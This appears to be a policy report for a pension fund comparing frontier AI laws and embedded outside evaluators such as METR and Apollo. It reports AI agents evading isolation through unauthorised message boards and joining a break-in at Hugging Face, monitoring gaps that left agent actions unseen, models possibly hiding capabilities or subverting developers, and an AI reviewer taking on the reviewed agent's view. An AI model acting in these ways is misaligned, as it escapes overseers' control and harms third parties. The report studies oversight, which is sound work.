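The fund may benefit most from the Act's ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how the developer manages it. The ban exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, but it also covers statements outside the documents the Act requires. If a developer wrote to the fund that its safety chief could halt any training run, and knew this was untrue, the attorney general could presumably act on the letter, so the fund has a reason to ask for answers in writing.

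From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must also produce a yearly report of anonymised, combined incident data. The fund will be able to see whether the industry reports many incidents or few, but not which companies had them.

### New York and Illinois

New York's law started out stricter than California's. The bill legislators passed in 2025 would have banned developers from releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul thought the bill imposed broad duties without enough detail, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She agreed to amendments that removed the ban and brought the bill close to California's law.

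The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* still differs from California's law in several ways. A framework must describe "in detail" how the developer handles each topic, whereas California requires it to describe how the developer "approaches" each one. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it happened. They need the state's agreement to use an alternative timetable for their summaries of internal risk, whereas developers in California set that timetable themselves. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

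A large developer must file a disclosure statement and pay its share of the cost of supervision before it may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. The statement covers names, addresses, contacts and major owners, not the model's safety, so the requirement is not a safety licence. A missing or false statement can cost the developer $1,000 a day, according to PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828*.

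The more promising feature of New York's law is the office it creates inside the Department of Financial Services, which is used to supervising banks and insurers. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the office can make rules. The office might ask for more detail about decisions to train a model, although a developer could challenge a rule that went beyond the statute. The fund can write to the office during consultations on its rules, and a regulator may accept a pension fund's reasons for wanting the information more readily than a campaigner's.

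The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from January 2028. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a shift from self-reported compliance to independent verification. The developer pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes, though the developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and take no notes.

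The auditor has to judge whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, including the duty to follow its own framework, but not whether the framework is any good. If the framework requires a committee to meet before each release, a developer might pass even if the committee meets for five minutes and approves everything. However, the auditor must also assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for the rules have real power to carry them out. This is close to the fund's question about who can stop a training run.

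Within 30 days the developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the audit report. The state also receives a redacted copy, and the developer may keep the redactions even if the state asks to see the report. The private auditor may therefore know more than the authority that enforces the law. The first reports will probably not appear until well into 2028. If Anthropic's forecast is right, AI may by then have been doing much of the companies' research for a year.

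Developers had some influence on these terms. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that lawmakers amended the bill to address concerns from Anthropic and others about auditors' qualifications and proprietary information, and delayed the start from 2027 to 2028. The penalties match New York's, according to Carahsoft's *Illinois SB 315* (2026). MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI calls the spread of these nearly identical laws "reverse federalism" and supports it because it hopes the laws will amount to a national standard.

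### The European Union

The EU AI Act is the only one of these laws that lets a public authority examine a model for itself. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. It sets no minimum revenue. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. It must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents.

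The Commission can demand documents, appoint independent experts and require access to the model, including its source code. If it finds a serious risk, it can order the company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with turnover of $400 billion, roughly that of Alphabet, 3% would be $12 billion.

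The Act is brief about how to manage these risks, and a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025 fills in the details. Following the code is the simplest way to show compliance. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Meta must still obey the Act but can argue that it does so by other means.

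Under the code, a developer gives the Commission's AI Office its safety framework and a report on each model. It has between two and fifteen days to make an initial report of a serious incident, depending on the kind of harm. Developers have five days to report the theft of a model or a model copying itself out of the company's control. Both count as serious cybersecurity breaches even if nobody is hurt, so the AI Office may learn of incidents that California's government does not.

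The public gets much less. Signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and can remove sensitive material. A Dutch pension fund therefore has no right to see what Alphabet sends the AI Office, even though its savers live where the law applies.

### Plans for systems that do not exist yet

The American laws require a framework to cover decisions to release a model and to use it extensively inside the company. None of the ten topics is the decision to start or stop training. A developer could write a complete framework without forecasting when AI will automate its research or explaining what it would do if its safety research failed. It can include such things voluntarily, but would then have to keep to them.

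The EU code goes further by requiring signatories to estimate when they expect to have a model that exceeds the highest level of risk their models have already reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, but they must explain their assumptions. They must also describe, in broad terms, the safeguards they would need at each level of risk, though they define the levels themselves. The forecast and the planned safeguards are two of the five parts of a long-term plan.

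| Law | Deadline for reporting an incident | Maximum penalty | How far it covers future systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 15 days | $1 million per violation | Only what the developer puts in its framework |
| New York | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million | The same |
| Illinois | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million | The same, with a yearly audit of compliance |
| EU | 2 to 15 days under the code | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | Forecasts and planned safeguards for at least one level not yet reached |

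The American laws cover internal use better than the EU Act does. The EU Act applies to models that a company places on the market, so a model used only for internal research can fall outside it. California expects summaries of the risk from such a model. A developer that used its strongest system only to design a successor might therefore have to give California's emergency office more information than it gives the Commission.

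### One document for the law, another for the company

A duty to follow a safety framework is only as demanding as the framework, which the developer writes. Mowshowitz thinks companies can easily exploit this. He points out that Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 in addition to its Responsible Scaling Policy, and concludes that the company will, if necessary, make one submission for the law and a different one "for real".

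When Anthropic published its compliance framework in December 2025, it said the framework would serve for SB 53 and other legal requirements, while its scaling policy would remain voluntary and could go beyond the law or differ from it. The compliance framework sets tiers of capability and describes safeguards against cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and sabotage by the model itself or loss of control over it.

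The division matters most for promises to pause. If Anthropic had made its old promise to pause in its legal framework, California would have required it to publish a justification within 30 days of weakening the promise in February 2026. Breaking the promise without first changing it could have brought a penalty. Because Anthropic treats the scaling policy as voluntary, it could presumably make the change without having to justify it or risking a penalty, but it published its reasons anyway.

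A careful company might still have good reasons to keep a voluntary document separate from the legal one. Lawyers have to be sure that the company can carry out every sentence of the legal document. If all the company's ambitions became enforceable, they would advise removing them, and outsiders would learn less. SB 53's ban on misleading statements also covers the voluntary document, because it applies to any statement about how the company manages catastrophic risk.

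An attorney general might also argue that SB 53 covers Anthropic's scaling policy. The law defines a frontier AI framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and the policy fits that definition fairly well. A court might decide that a developer cannot choose which of its safety policies the law covers, but no court has yet ruled on this.

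Mowshowitz is right that the arrangement lets a company keep its most important promises out of reach of the law. This doesn't prove that Anthropic runs its business differently from what it tells California, and no outsider has shown that it does. The fund could ask Anthropic to list the commitments in its scaling policy that are missing from the compliance framework and explain each omission. The arrangement will also matter for the Illinois audits from 2028, because an auditor checking legal compliance would start from the compliance framework and might never read the scaling policy.

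### Access that developers agree to

Government testing institutes have gained access to new models without any of these powers. In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the US government's institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), access to major new models before and after release. The UK's AI Security Institute has similar arrangements. Later that year the two institutes jointly tested a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release and published their findings.

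These agreements can change a product quickly. In 2025 CAISI found two security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that, combined with another weakness, could have let an attacker take over the computer session the agent was using. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. British testers also sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse. But the developer decides which models the institutes test and for how long, and the tests cover existing models, not plans for the next ones.

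OpenAI wants a stronger CAISI that would also measure how far AI is improving itself. A commentary in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that OpenAI's blueprint lists obligations that must be introduced in sequence, without stating their prerequisites. For example, a law requiring severe-risk tests next year would achieve little if the government did not yet have anyone who could run them.

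On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page voluntary commitment. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon are not among them. Each company promised to:

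- monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment
- give an internal team the power to check that this monitoring works
- bring in an independent auditor or evaluator to assess the controls
- have an independent committee of the board receive the reports and make sure that the company fixes any problems

The accord covers training as well as release, which the state laws mostly do not. It also puts a board member in charge, so the fund knows whom to write to. But it does not set a result at which training must stop, and its four commitments do not include publishing the evaluator's findings. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no government-appointed auditor or common method of testing. An "independent" committee may also have little independence at Meta, where Zuckerberg's votes decide who sits on the board.

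Trump called the accord morally binding and said companies should police themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The text adds that it may eventually make sense to turn the steps into law. Until then, the fund could ask each signatory to name its evaluator and the director who chairs the committee. A company that cannot name them a year after signing has probably not done much.

The attorneys general of Delaware and California got firmer promises from OpenAI because it needed them not to oppose its restructuring in October 2025. On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards, including halting a model's release. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits on the foundation's board but not the company's, though he may observe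 the company's board meetings. The foundation had a year to ensure that at least two of its directors, including Kolter, did not also serve on the company's board.

The attorneys general also receive advance notice of significant changes to OpenAI's governance, which is some of the warning the fund would like to have. They can go to court if OpenAI breaks its commitments. These conditions are more specific than any of the state AI laws about who may stop a model, but they concern release and do not clearly give the committee the power to halt training. They also bind only OpenAI, because no other developer was seeking permission to restructure a charity.

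### Questions that companies must answer

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can order companies to answer detailed questions even when it does not suspect them of breaking the law. In January 2024 it sent such orders to Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI about their investments and partnerships. A staff report a year later described contracts that gave cloud companies consultation rights, some control and some exclusivity, and required developers to spend much of the investment on those companies' computing services. The fund could not have obtained those contracts, and Anthropic did not publish comparable details until its prospectus.

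In September 2025 the FTC sent another set of orders to seven companies, including Alphabet, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, about chatbots that act as companions. It asked how they test for harm to children before and after release, and how they make money from users' attention. A developer could ask the FTC to narrow the questions but, unlike with a request from a testing institute or a pension fund, could not simply decline to answer.

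Neither inquiry asked how a company would control much more capable systems. The FTC is responsible for consumer protection and competition. It could ask whether a company's public claims about safety are true, because false claims can deceive consumers, even if a question about when Anthropic would stop training might seem out of place. The answers would be confidential, and outsiders would have to wait for a report, which the FTC might never write.

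### Bills in Congress

Congress has passed no law on frontier AI, but several members want the federal government to have powers that the states lack. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, would require developers to submit models to the Department of Energy for testing before release. Developers would also have to hand over code, training data and model weights on request, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Those that refused would face daily fines.

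The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House by Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models. Senators John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz have drafted a separate bill on catastrophic risks, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), from the AI policy publication Transformer, compares the leading proposals. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. A discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, though most of it would take 18 months to start. Both proposals and the revised FRONTIER Act would leave stronger state laws in place.

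The White House has proposed a policy framework that would override state AI laws and create no new regulator, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If Congress adopted it without putting similar duties in federal law, the fund would lose both the published frameworks and the Illinois audits.

### Anthropic's draft bill and Amodei's principles

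Anthropic's position on regulation became stricter during 2026. In June, Amodei wrote that transparency laws were no longer enough and that the government should block or reverse releases that fail high safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In October, Anthropic was circulating a draft federal bill in Congress. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026) set out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and standards that rise with a model's capabilities.

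The draft bill and the principles differ considerably, though they appeared only about six weeks apart. The table's information on the draft bill comes from CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* and Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. Its information on the principles comes from Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) and Mowshowitz.

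| Point | Draft bill, October 2026 | Amodei's principles, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| When the government could step in | A foreseeable, imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring over 50 people, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control | A model poses an unacceptable risk, or its safeguards do not match its capabilities |
| Who would decide | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | A public authority, following clear procedures |
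| What it could stop | Release or use | Release, internal use or training |
| State laws | Overrides them on disclosure, audits and incident reports | A federal minimum, which states could exceed in most areas |

The word "imminent" would make the power in the draft hard to use. If the evidence were as inconclusive as Anthropic's biology tests, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a judge of an imminent danger that the company's own scientists could not confirm. The judge would probably refuse, and the model would stay on sale while the evidence remained unclear.

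The draft would also bar every other federal agency from suspending a model. In June 2026 the government used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. A company can fairly argue that a decision like that should go before a judge, but the clause would remove the only power Washington had used to take a frontier model off the market.

Amodei's principles come closer to addressing the fund's question than any law now in force in the United States. He wants developers to assess the risks of a frontier model when they begin training it, and again when they start using it internally or release it. If the model is much more capable than its predecessors, the company would then wait about 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next generation, so that people have time to examine it. A regulator could extend the wait. Complying with these rules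 would not protect a company from being sued for negligence.

Anthropic has started applying some of this to itself. It postponed the main training of its next model from November to January 2027 to improve security and alignment, and says it will wait longer if the improvements fall short. It is also testing a 14-day version of the waiting period, less than a quarter of the shortest period Amodei wants in law. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* quotes him as saying that no safety incident prompted the delay. For the fund, this is a rare example of a developer naming a condition for starting to train, though Anthropic alone judges whether the condition has been met.

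### Developers writing their own rules

The News International points out that Anthropic, which wrote the draft bill, is one of the companies it would regulate. Critics suspect that developers propose rules they can already meet but smaller rivals may find expensive. Anthropic's draft does contain terms that suit a developer. It covers fewer kinds of weapon than SB 53, leaves the company to pay its evaluators, and would replace some state laws that Anthropic once supported.

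Other critics think regulation of this kind doesn't address the main problem. Representative Greg Casar, who has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban superintelligent AI, replied to Amodei that AI too powerful for humans to control should be illegal, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Amodei argues that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might get ahead and because he believes AI can be built safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz, who supports much of the proposal, wants a better explanation of how the company would notice it was wrong.

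Anthropic replies that the draft bill follows proposals it had published in June, and calls them sensible. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) confirms this and notes that those rules would apply only to developers that earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research. These thresholds answer part of the complaint about small rivals. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" and said it was more than other frontier developers had done, though weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Amodei writes that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

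Legislators need developers' help because few people outside the companies know how training works. That help is most dangerous in the definitions, such as what counts as imminent or as an incident, where a small change can remove most of a law's force with little notice. A company's public principles may also be stricter than the text its lobbyists give congressional offices. The fund could ask Anthropic whether it still supports the October draft, and whether it would now back a bill with Amodei's power to stop training. As a shareholder, it can put the same question to Alphabet and Meta, which have so far proposed less.

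## Independent evaluators working inside the companies

California can penalise a developer for breaking its own safety framework, but it has no inspectors inside the company to spot a breach. The embedded evaluators that Amodei proposed in September might spot one, because they would have continuing access close to an employee's. They would check that the company keeps to its own practices, report incidents and help assess alignment. They would also examine both the finished models and how the company trains them.

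Suppose a developer promises that a committee will review every large training run. A tester who arrives a week before release can test the model but cannot tell whether the committee met. An evaluator working inside the company could read the minutes, talk to the members and notice if a run began without a review.

### The comparison with bank examiners

Amodei cites banking as a precedent, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which regulates national banks in the United States, has long kept teams of examiners at the largest ones year-round. These examiners learn which meetings matter and can return to the same problem month after month. An embedded evaluator would have the same advantages over a visiting tester.

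A bank examiner has a statutory right to see the bank's records, and the regulator can fine the bank, remove executives or restrict its business. By contrast, the nonprofit METR is in Anthropic's offices because Anthropic invited it. If METR found that Anthropic had broken a promise, it could say so publicly but could not order anyone to fix the problem, and Anthropic could decline to renew the arrangement.

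Banks also pay for their own supervision, but the conflict of interest is limited because the fees are compulsory and a bank cannot cut them or pick a more lenient examiner. The system worked badly when banks did have a choice. In 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision, which was funded by fees from the firms it supervised and had a reputation for leniency. Congress later abolished the office. AI developers choose their own evaluators, so their position is closer to Countrywide's than to a large bank's today.

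Evaluators who work alongside a developer's researchers for two years may become reluctant to challenge the company, which is a reason to rotate them. In 2012 Carmen Segarra, a Federal Reserve examiner stationed at Goldman Sachs, secretly recorded colleagues who seemed reluctant to challenge the bank.

Unlike bank examiners, evaluators can publish their findings. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved supervisory warnings that confidentiality rules had kept from its shareholders. A pension fund that invests in an AI company might learn more from an evaluator who can publish, even one without legal powers, than from a supervisor with full access who must keep the findings confidential.

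### What METR can see and publish at Anthropic

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams, Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with the six as they would with colleagues who work on alignment, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

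METR can publish its findings on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices without prior approval. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrowly defined categories, and METR may publicly dispute a redaction if it does not reveal the contents. If METR wrote that Anthropic had removed evidence central to its conclusions for no good reason, the fund would have a specific issue to raise with the board.

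Reuters describes customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture as off limits to METR, while CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* describes them as material that Anthropic may redact. The difference matters because an evaluator can say whether omitted material was important only if it has read it. Legal privilege deserves the most attention because, if Anthropic's lawyers led an inquiry into a safety failure, much of the record might be privileged, and METR could be unable to examine the episode it most needed to review.

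METR is so far the only evaluator in the highest of three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without permission, on much the same terms as METR. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access afterwards. While SecureBio remains in the lowest tier, if it publishes nothing, outsiders will not know whether it had nothing to report or Anthropic withheld permission.

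These terms came out of a dispute over what reviewers could publish. Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over this because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open. The day before the announcement, METR published proposals for private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. The reported agreement deals with redactions but sets no deadline for publication.

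### Accenture and the open letter

In September, before it named METR, Anthropic announced that the consulting company Accenture would be its first embedded evaluator, with Accenture's AI business Faculty leading the work. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

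Accenture also makes money from Claude. In December 2025, it and Anthropic formed a joint business group to bring Claude to large organisations, and Anthropic said about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on Claude. A harsh finding about Claude could therefore cost Accenture sales.

A group of evaluators objected to such arrangements in an open letter, arguing that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the labs they assess. Congress imposed a similar rule on financial auditors in 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed, banning them from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. In 2000 Enron had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. Accenture would fail the letter's condition on any reasonable reading of "significant". Its appointment also fits poorly with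 Anthropic's own criteria. According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*, these include independence from the developer, such as holding no shares in it and receiving no funding from it.

Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has settled the standards for evaluators' access, reporting and funding. Accenture can supply far more engineers than any nonprofit, so it could usefully run tests and help fix the problems they reveal. But the fund should not rely on Accenture's word that Anthropic has kept a promise.

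METR does much better on the letter's condition. It takes no payment from developers for its assessments, though it accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models during an investigation in the summer. METR's *Updates* reports funding commitments of around $71 million from other sources in the six months to August 2026. Anthropic takes in that much revenue about every nine hours. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University quoted in CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), thinks money is the basic problem because nobody has worked out a viable business model for evaluators.

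But even an evaluator that takes no money depends on the developer for access. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, their report on that summer investigation, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) write that METR's work relies on good relationships with companies, and that they were conscious they might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again. This affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. A legal right of access could remove that pressure in a way that a rule about commercial ties cannot, and Amodei now proposes embedded evaluators as one of his principles for legislation.

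The letter's condition also doesn't cover ties to competitors. In November OpenAI appointed Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, as one of its evaluators. Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, had invested in Goodfire in 2025. The stake may be too small to matter, but a good rule would require evaluators to disclose it.

Developers could deal with much of this by paying into a common fund that chose the evaluators and assigned them to companies. They would still bear the cost, as banks do, but would no longer choose their own evaluators.

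### What the other developers have promised and done

Altman promised in September that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment. OpenAI had already tried something similar on a small scale. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and another safety nonprofit, Redwood Research, each sent one researcher to test the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. According to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers saw internal code and documents and spoke to some technical staff. OpenAI had someone accompany them on site, and the devices it issued them never left the building.

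The researchers found several new vulnerabilities, one of which could have left hundreds of an agent's actions unmonitored. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. The researchers could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. OpenAI says it has fixed all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified the fixes.

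On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The evaluators can see material such as source code, training data and checkpoints (copies of a model saved partway through training), but OpenAI grants access according to what each evaluation needs. They must therefore know what to ask for, and may miss problems that an employee would stumble on while looking for something else. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge, though he thinks they may satisfy the White House accord, which asks for less. OpenAI calls this a first phase, so it may still do what Altman promised.

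Apollo is sending six people to OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. It will assess four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers, that strong tests do not bring out this behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitoring would detect the reasoning behind it. OpenAI can ask for redactions, even of evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

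Employees may also be nervous about talking to evaluators. In October OpenAI dismissed three people, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this, and outsiders cannot tell who is right. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak. If they are, evaluators will learn less from them, whatever the reason for the dismissals. OpenAI could help by publishing rules on what staff may tell evaluators, with protection for those who follow them.

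Google, Meta and xAI have signed the White House accord, but none appears to have announced evaluators with access like METR's at Anthropic. Google and Meta did take part, along with Anthropic and OpenAI, in a METR pilot that assessed the risk from AI agents working inside the companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) says that each participant gave access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning. This access was valuable because outsiders usually see only released models, but the assessment covered a single month. xAI did not take part.

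| Exercise in 2026 | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood on OpenAI's monitoring, July to August | Two people with internal code and documents, accompanied on site | A broad summary; they could not independently disclose redactions |
| METR and Redwood on the Hugging Face incident, July to August | Three people on site for six days, with data that OpenAI supplied | A full report; OpenAI could redact non-public information |
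| METR on misalignment at Anthropic, October | Anthropic's internal risk report only | Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it |
| METR inside Anthropic, from October | Six people with access like that of Anthropic's risk teams | No veto; narrow redactions, which METR can dispute publicly |
| Apollo inside OpenAI, from November | Six people for four months, with access as each evaluation needs | Two reports; Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions |

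### What METR has concluded about Anthropic

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports and criticized at least one. In a February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. METR (2026) replied in May that the report did not adequately support this conclusion, though the conclusion might still have been correct.

The October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), covered the August report's chapter on misalignment. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version, under an agreement made before METR had employee-like access. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing from it.

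Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its case on eight claims. One is that its models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities. Another is that severe misalignment across all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and others concern the safeguards that would limit the harm. Jurkovic and colleagues agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

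For an investor interested in the long-term plan, the reason for the verdict matters more than the verdict. Limited capabilities are only a temporary protection, because Anthropic is working hard to make its models more capable. With each new model, safety will depend more on safeguards and alignment training, the parts of the case that METR found least convincing. A fund that read only "outside reviewers agree the risk is low" would be too reassured.

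Anthropic redacted some examples from the published report of the review. These examples had led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Without such examples, a summary can easily make a monitoring system look better than it is. A monitor that catches 95 of 100 staged attempts at misbehaviour sounds fairly good, for instance, but examples might show that the five it missed were the most dangerous, or that any human reader would have spotted them.

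Companies could correct for this without publishing details that might help someone evade a monitor. An evaluator that has read both versions of a report could state whether the missing material would make a reader think better or worse of the safeguards.

Other evidence also points to weak monitoring. In March, a METR staff member spent three weeks testing part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. METR and Redwood later made similar findings at OpenAI.

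By November METR had far more information. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic shared a private version of the report and extensive other data. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

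METR's accompanying study estimated that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. At that rate, progress that used to take a year would take between four and about nine months. The threshold in Anthropic's policy is a doubling, which falls within the study's range. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has probably crossed the threshold.

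Anthropic redacted the analysis of what might slow this progress, along with some of the findings that most influenced METR's conclusions about risk. METR could still tell investors that something important was missing. Investors can read that research has sped up, but they cannot see METR's evidence on whether it will keep speeding up, which a long-term plan depends on.

According to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's trustees had the power to request an outside review of the August report but had not used it.

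### The inquiry into the Hugging Face incident

Over the summer, Wijk and colleagues investigated the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but the investigators estimate that about 1,200 of them used an unauthorised message board and about 700 joined the attack.

On 29 July OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, nearly all about what the agents did and why. OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July, which left out the message boards that agents had been using in training since May and their later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. The investigators also agreed not to assess the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards or the quality of its own investigation and planned fixes. They learned a great deal about the agents, but their remit excluded the questions an investor would ask about OpenAI's control of the agents.

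Within that remit, OpenAI gave the investigators more access as the work went on. They had planned to spend two days on site, and at first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. After they pointed out the gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied a much larger set. They then chose 100 messages at random from the board and searched their data for the agent that had written each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Other evaluators who lack access to everything a company holds could use this method to test whether it has handed over most of the evidence.

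METR had set out beforehand what a thorough investigation of such an incident would need. The table compares these requirements, as reported by The Decoder, with what METR had at OpenAI.

| What METR says an inquiry needs | What it had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | One of the two models; OpenAI had shut down the research model that made up about 95% of the agents, and said its own researchers could not use it either |
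| Complete transcripts, or the means to reconstruct the incident | About 1,300 transcripts, most with small parts missing |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations in some depth with nine researchers |
| Searches of training data for similar behaviour | Nothing; how the behaviour arose in training was out of scope |

Many transcripts were also far too long for people to read, so the investigators relied on AI agents to analyse them. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the incident. The model made mistakes that the investigators did not catch for some time, and it often took on the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. The investigators did not notice it lying, but they were not confident that they would have detected a lie. Evaluators will meet this problem more often as AI systems produce more of the evidence.

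OpenAI could redact non-public information, and it limited how much of the agents' reasoning the investigators could quote. It also removed some context about how it had trained and used the research model. OpenAI separately hired the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. CrowdStrike's work may have covered some of what METR could not check, but the investigators did not see OpenAI's report before it came out and did not vouch for it.

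### Are six people enough?

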